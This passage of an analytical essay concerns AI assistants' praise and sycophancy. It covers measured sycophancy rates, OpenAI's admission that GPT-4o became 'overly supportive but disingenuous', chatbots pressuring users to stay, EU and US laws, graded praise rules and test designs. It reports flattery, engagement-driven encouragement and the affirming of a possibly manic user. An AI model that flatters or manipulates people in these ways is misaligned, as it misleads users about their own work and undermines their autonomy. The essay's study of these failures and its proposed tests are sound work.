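Askell and Carlsmith define manipulation as influencing people by illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency, which is close to Sunstein's view. They also forbid creating a false impression through selective emphasis, which covers an assistant that mentions only a story's one excellent scene. But Claude may choose what to emphasise out of compassion, as long as the person doesn't end up believing something false. If someone asks whether they could have saved a pet that died of a preventable illness, Claude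 can point out that the signs are much clearer in hindsight, without claiming that nothing could have been done.

Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as described. Willison (2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic reports measuring part of this gap. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to check conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance for sycophancy, including whether Claude's praise was proportional to the merit of their ideas. It found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. These figures depend on Anthropic's own definition of sycophancy and don't cover feedback on drafts. The figure for relationships is still worrying, because those conversations involve other people.

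### What the law requires

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only when the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or their social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is at least reasonably likely.

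Calling a weak story remarkable would almost never cause harm on that scale. A companion app that used guilt to keep a lonely teenager awake night after night would be a much stronger case. The ban covers techniques with either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, so a company couldn't necessarily defend itself by showing that it meant no harm. But because of the word "purposefully", it's debatable whether the ban covers flattery that emerged from training without anyone wanting it.

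New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. It requires companies to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human, and to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, has similar requirements. Under the California law, if the company knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must also, by default, suggest a break and repeat that it isn't human at least every three hours.

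Neither law regulates praise. An early draft of the California bill would have required companies to take reasonable steps to prevent their chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use the chatbot more, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. A companion chatbot in California can therefore meet the law's requirements on reminders and still compliment the user in every reply.

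### Nine rules, graded

Each rule below has one of three grades. A rule is well supported if many experiments agree on its main point, or if it follows from an argument that doesn't depend on disputed data. It is modestly supported if the evidence is limited, inconsistent or mostly about children. The third grade is for rules that developers would have good reason to follow even if no experiment ever showed harm.

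| Rule | Grade | Main weakness in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Name what the person did well | Well supported | Few tests of specific against vague praise |
| Match praise to the work | Well supported | Effects on motivation are uncertain |
| Avoid person praise | Modestly supported | Small or inconsistent effects in adults |
| Avoid praise that pressures | Modestly supported | Few comparisons with no praise |
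| Pair praise with what to change | Well supported | The tests added advice to criticism, not to praise |
| Add no rewards for tasks people already enjoy | Well supported | Few tests in software |
| Don't choose encouragement for time spent | Mainly ethical | Nobody has measured the effect on motivation |
| Cheer on request, without false statements | Mainly ethical | No direct tests |
| Take more care with children and distressed users | Mainly ethical | Few data on distressed users |

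**The assistant should name what the person did well.** Positive feedback raised intrinsic motivation in the meta-analyses by Deci and colleagues and by Lehtivuori, so if the assistant finds a good scene, it should tell the writer. The case for naming the scene is weaker, because vague praise worked just as well in Morris and Zentall's study of kindergartners. But specific praise lets a writer check it by rereading the scene and try to do the same thing again, which a word like "remarkable" does not.

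**Praise should match the work.** If an assistant praises good and bad work alike, its praise carries almost no information about quality. This follows from Bayes' rule, so no experiment is needed to support the recommendation. The assistant doesn't have to list every flaw, but it must respond differently to a worse story. Inflated praise may also discourage some children with low self-esteem, though the evidence for that is weaker.

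**An assistant should avoid person praise**, such as "you're a natural". This kind of praise may make failure harder to take, though later experiments found smaller effects than the first ones did, or none. An assistant loses almost nothing by leaving it out, so modest evidence is enough to justify the rule. The rule shouldn't be a developer's first priority, however, because AI models exaggerate the quality of the work more often than they praise the person.

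**Avoid praise that pressures.** Deci and colleagues found that controlling praise lowered intrinsic motivation, though perhaps only slightly. The assistant should leave out phrases such as "you should keep this up" and any suggestion that it will be disappointed if the writer stops.

**Praise should come with advice on what to change.** Advice made criticism much less discouraging in the studies Fong and colleagues combined, and even the low end of their estimate would be a useful effect. This rule doesn't extend to making the changes for the writer, since people who had relied on an AI for answers did worse once Liu and colleagues took it away.

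An assistant should keep correcting mistakes even when the user would rather it didn't. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, argue that an AI tutor should stay "kind-but-correct" when a student pleads not to be told they are wrong. They count a response as sycophantic only if it endorses or blurs a misconception after the student has pressed the tutor to agree, not merely because it is warm or cautious.

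**Apps should not add rewards for tasks people already enjoy.** Both sides of the long dispute over rewards agreed that people become less interested in an enjoyable task when they expect a tangible reward just for doing it. A writing app should therefore not give badges for daily practice to people who write for pleasure. Badges are less risky in an app for vocabulary drills, which people are less likely to enjoy in the first place. The evidence comes from rewards such as certificates, so applying it to on-screen badges is an inference, though a fairly small one.

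**Don't choose encouragement to increase time spent.** There is evidence that this can produce bad replies. OpenAI described the GPT-4o of April 2025 as "overly supportive but disingenuous", in a statement quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. De Freitas and colleagues showed that pressure at the end of a chat delays people from leaving. But no experiment shows that encouragement chosen to lengthen sessions makes people enjoy writing less, and it could make them enjoy it more. The rule rests on the idea that people should decide how to spend their own time, and that a compliment shouldn't have a commercial purpose the recipient would object to.

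**An assistant should encourage people on request without making false statements.** Askell and Carlsmith distinguish sincere assertions from performative ones, which both sides know are not the speaker's own view. If a writer asks Claude to play an adoring fan, Claude isn't lying when it calls the story a masterpiece. But if the writer sincerely asks whether the story is ready for a magazine, Claude should drop the role and give its real assessment. If the writer asks only for encouragement, Claude doesn't need to pretend, because it can encourage them with true statements.

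**Assistants should take more care with children and distressed users.** Most of the evidence against person praise and inflated praise comes from children. Since an assistant often can't tell a user's age, and adults lose little without such praise, the simplest policy is to avoid it with everyone.

For distressed users, the case depends more on how much harm a mistake could do. The 2025 Model Spec told the assistant to acknowledge people's feelings without giving unrealistic reassurance or affirming unfounded beliefs. In one example, a user who hasn't slept for two nights wants to fly to Iceland the next day to "connect the final dots". OpenAI rejected a reply that began by admiring the user's energy, because the sleeplessness and the travel plan are signs of mania. The same enthusiasm would be harmless if the user were planning an ordinary holiday.

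OpenAI also suggested telling people in difficulty that they had shown a lot of resilience in handling their situation. This is risky if the assistant knows little about how they have handled it. OpenAI's suggestion to tell them that reaching out takes a lot of strength is safer because they have just reached out.

### The case against too much restraint

If a developer tried to prevent flattery by telling the assistant to stop praising people, that would remove much of what makes positive feedback useful, including the benefit that modest praise seems to have for children with low self-esteem.

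Users were also less satisfied with blunt assistants in Naveed and Fain's study, and people who give up on a blunt assistant may switch to one that flatters them more. Kasneci and Kasneci acknowledge that strong correction can make some learners less engaged or less persistent, so a tutor who softens it may be making a reasonable trade-off.

Some people depend on the warmth of AI. *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) studied 24 adults who used general-purpose AI for emotional support at least once a week, using 92 diary entries, 75 chat transcripts and interviews with every participant. Most participants valued the AI's information, personal advice and the positive emotions it gave them, and had fewer social and privacy worries than when they relied on people. The AI's positive, personalised language seemed to help build their trust, but also to discourage them from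 remembering that it was a machine. The study covered frequent users who chose this kind of support and excluded anyone taking medication for their mental health, so it can't show whether the warmth is good for people in general.

Mowshowitz objects to restraint for another reason. He criticises OpenAI for removing terms such as "kindness" and "love humanity" from the Model Spec along with its style guidance, because he doesn't think loving humanity is a matter of style. His point also applies to praise, since an assistant told only to avoid flattery could do so without caring whether the writer succeeds.

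These arguments are good reasons to keep warmth and deserved praise, but they don't justify false praise. Most of the benefits come from encouragement that an honest assistant could also give. Honest encouragement is harder when a story has almost nothing good in it, because the reply will sometimes be less pleasant and may reduce the writer's motivation. The assistant can still encourage the writer by explaining what to try next. If the writer gives up anyway, developers should weigh that loss against the time and money a misled writer might spend.

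### Three replies to the same story

Suppose the new writer's story is about two sisters looking for their dead father's will. In the first scene, the older sister absent-mindedly lays a third place at the table. At the end, the sisters meet a stranger on a train who happens to have the will in his bag. The sisters sound alike throughout. The writer explains that this is their first story, that they want to get better at fiction, and asks what the assistant thinks. A flattering assistant might reply:

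> What a remarkable story! You're a natural, and readers will fall in love with these sisters. Don't stop now. I can't wait to read your next one tonight!

This reply would suit almost any story about sisters. It praises the person, gives no information about the work and presses the writer to return the same evening. A cold reply might be:

> The plot is resolved by coincidence. The sisters' dialogue is indistinguishable. The story is not of publishable quality.

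Everything in the cold reply is true, and the writer would learn more from it than from the flattery. But it leaves out the good opening, which the writer may then cut, and it doesn't explain how to fix anything. A calibrated reply could be:

> The third place at the table works well, because it shows that the older sister is grieving before anyone mentions it. The ending is weaker, because the stranger just happens to have the will. If the sisters hear about him in the second scene, their search could lead them to him. The sisters also sound alike, so you could try giving the younger one shorter, blunter sentences. I wouldn't send the story to a magazine yet, but both problems can be fixed in a revision. You could start with either one, or come back to the story after a break.

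| Sentence in the calibrated reply | Rule it follows |
|---|---|
| The third place at the table | Name what the person did well. The writer learns which detail worked and why. |
| The weaker ending | Match praise to the work. A story with a better ending would not get this sentence. |
| Hearing about the stranger earlier | Pair praise with what to change. The writer gets a possible solution but still has to write it. |
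| The sisters' voices | Pair praise with what to change, and avoid person praise. The comment concerns the dialogue, not the writer's talent. |
| Not ready for a magazine | Match praise to the work. Without this sentence, the writer might take the friendly tone as a sign that the story is nearly finished. |
| Where to start | Avoid praise that pressures, and don't choose encouragement for time spent. The writer can stop without disappointing anyone. |

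The fifth sentence is the most debatable, because the writer didn't mention magazines. It could seem harsh to someone who writes only for friends. An assistant that doesn't know what the writer has in mind could ask, or leave the sentence out and answer plainly if the question comes up.

The reply would also depend on the writer and the request. For a writer who wanted only encouragement, the assistant could write, "You've finished a whole story, and that gives you something to revise. On to the next page!" Both statements about the draft are true, and neither is a judgment of its quality. For a child, one compliment and one suggestion would probably be enough. No experiment has tested this exact reply, and the rules might work less well together than separately.

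### How a developer could test a rule

A developer can begin with tests that involve no users. Kasneci and Kasneci built a benchmark from 360 common misconceptions in six subjects. For each, a simulated student defends the mistake by using advanced jargon, citing an authority such as class notes, or asking the tutor not to call it wrong. Combining these three kinds of pressure with three levels of student confidence gives nine versions of each misconception, or 3,240 in total. Because the mistake stays the same across the nine versions, any change in the tutor's answer must come from the pressure, the student's confidence, or random variation.

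The same design would work for fiction. A developer could collect 40 stories that experienced editors have rated, and submit each one with four different messages, such as "a friend wrote this", "I wrote this" and "please don't tell me it's bad". The assistant's assessment should depend only on the story. Half the stories should be good, because a test that penalises only excessive praise would give a perfect score to an assistant that never praises.

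The replies are hard to judge because tactfully correcting a user can look much like politely giving in. Kasneci and Kasneci therefore used two judges and reported how often the judges disagreed. The developer should also decide in advance what score would delay a release. OpenAI has promised to let such problems block a launch (quoted in Willison, 2025), and this promise would be easier to check if the company published the threshold.

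#### Whether people keep writing

To test the effect on motivation, the developer could adapt the free-choice measure. It could randomly assign consenting new users to two versions of an assistant that give the same advice, with only one adding praise. After two months, the assistant would stop evaluating stories for both groups, and the app would send no reminders. The developer would then count how many new stories people start over the next month and ask how much they enjoy writing. It should count new stories separately from revisions of old ones, as Vansteenkiste and Deci did with puzzles.

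The developer has to follow everyone it assigned, including people who stop using the app. If praise keeps more half-interested writers using the app, comparing only those who remain could make praise look harmful when it isn't.

Such a trial needs more people than most praise experiments had. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d, each group needs roughly

$$n\approx\frac{16}{d^2}.$$

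A study would need about 150 people per group to detect an effect of 0.33, the average for positive feedback, and about 400 per group to detect an effect of 0.2. Few university laboratories can easily recruit 800 writers, but a company with millions of users can.

#### Whether people judge their work accurately

To test self-assessment, the developer could ask writers to estimate the probability that independent editors would call their story good, and then have editors read it without knowing what the assistant said. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between each estimate and the result (1 for a good story, 0 for a weak one). Lower scores are better.

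The earlier example of the selective and generous reviewers, in which 30% of the drafts were good, shows how this would work. If writers draw the right conclusions from what they believe about the reviewer, their scores are as follows.

| Situation | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Selective reviewer, and writers know it | 0.12 |
| No reviewer, and everyone estimates 30% | 0.21 |
| Generous reviewer, and writers know it | 0.21 |
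| Generous reviewer whom writers believe to be selective | 0.32 |

Writers who trust the generous reviewer judge their work less accurately than writers who get no review. A developer could therefore compare how accurately its assistant's users judge their own work with how accurately people who get no evaluation judge theirs. If the users are less accurate, the assistant's praise is misleading them, however much they like it.

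#### What people endorse later

The third test would ask users to judge old replies once they know more. For example, three or six months after a conversation about a story, the developer could show the writer the original story, the assistant's reply and an independent editor's comments, and ask whether they are glad they got that reply. This comes close to Askell and Carlsmith's standard, which is that people should rely on an assistant only in ways they would endorse on reflection. Companies could also use the answers in training as an alternative to thumbs-up ratings or time spent.

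Hindsight can distort these answers. A writer who has just sold a story may forgive flattery, and one with ten rejections may blame an assistant that was fair. The developer can reduce this distortion by randomly assigning the kind of reply at the start, so that luck with magazines affects both groups about equally. It should also ask people who requested cheering whether they would request it again. If most of them would, a rule against cheering them on would be hard to defend.
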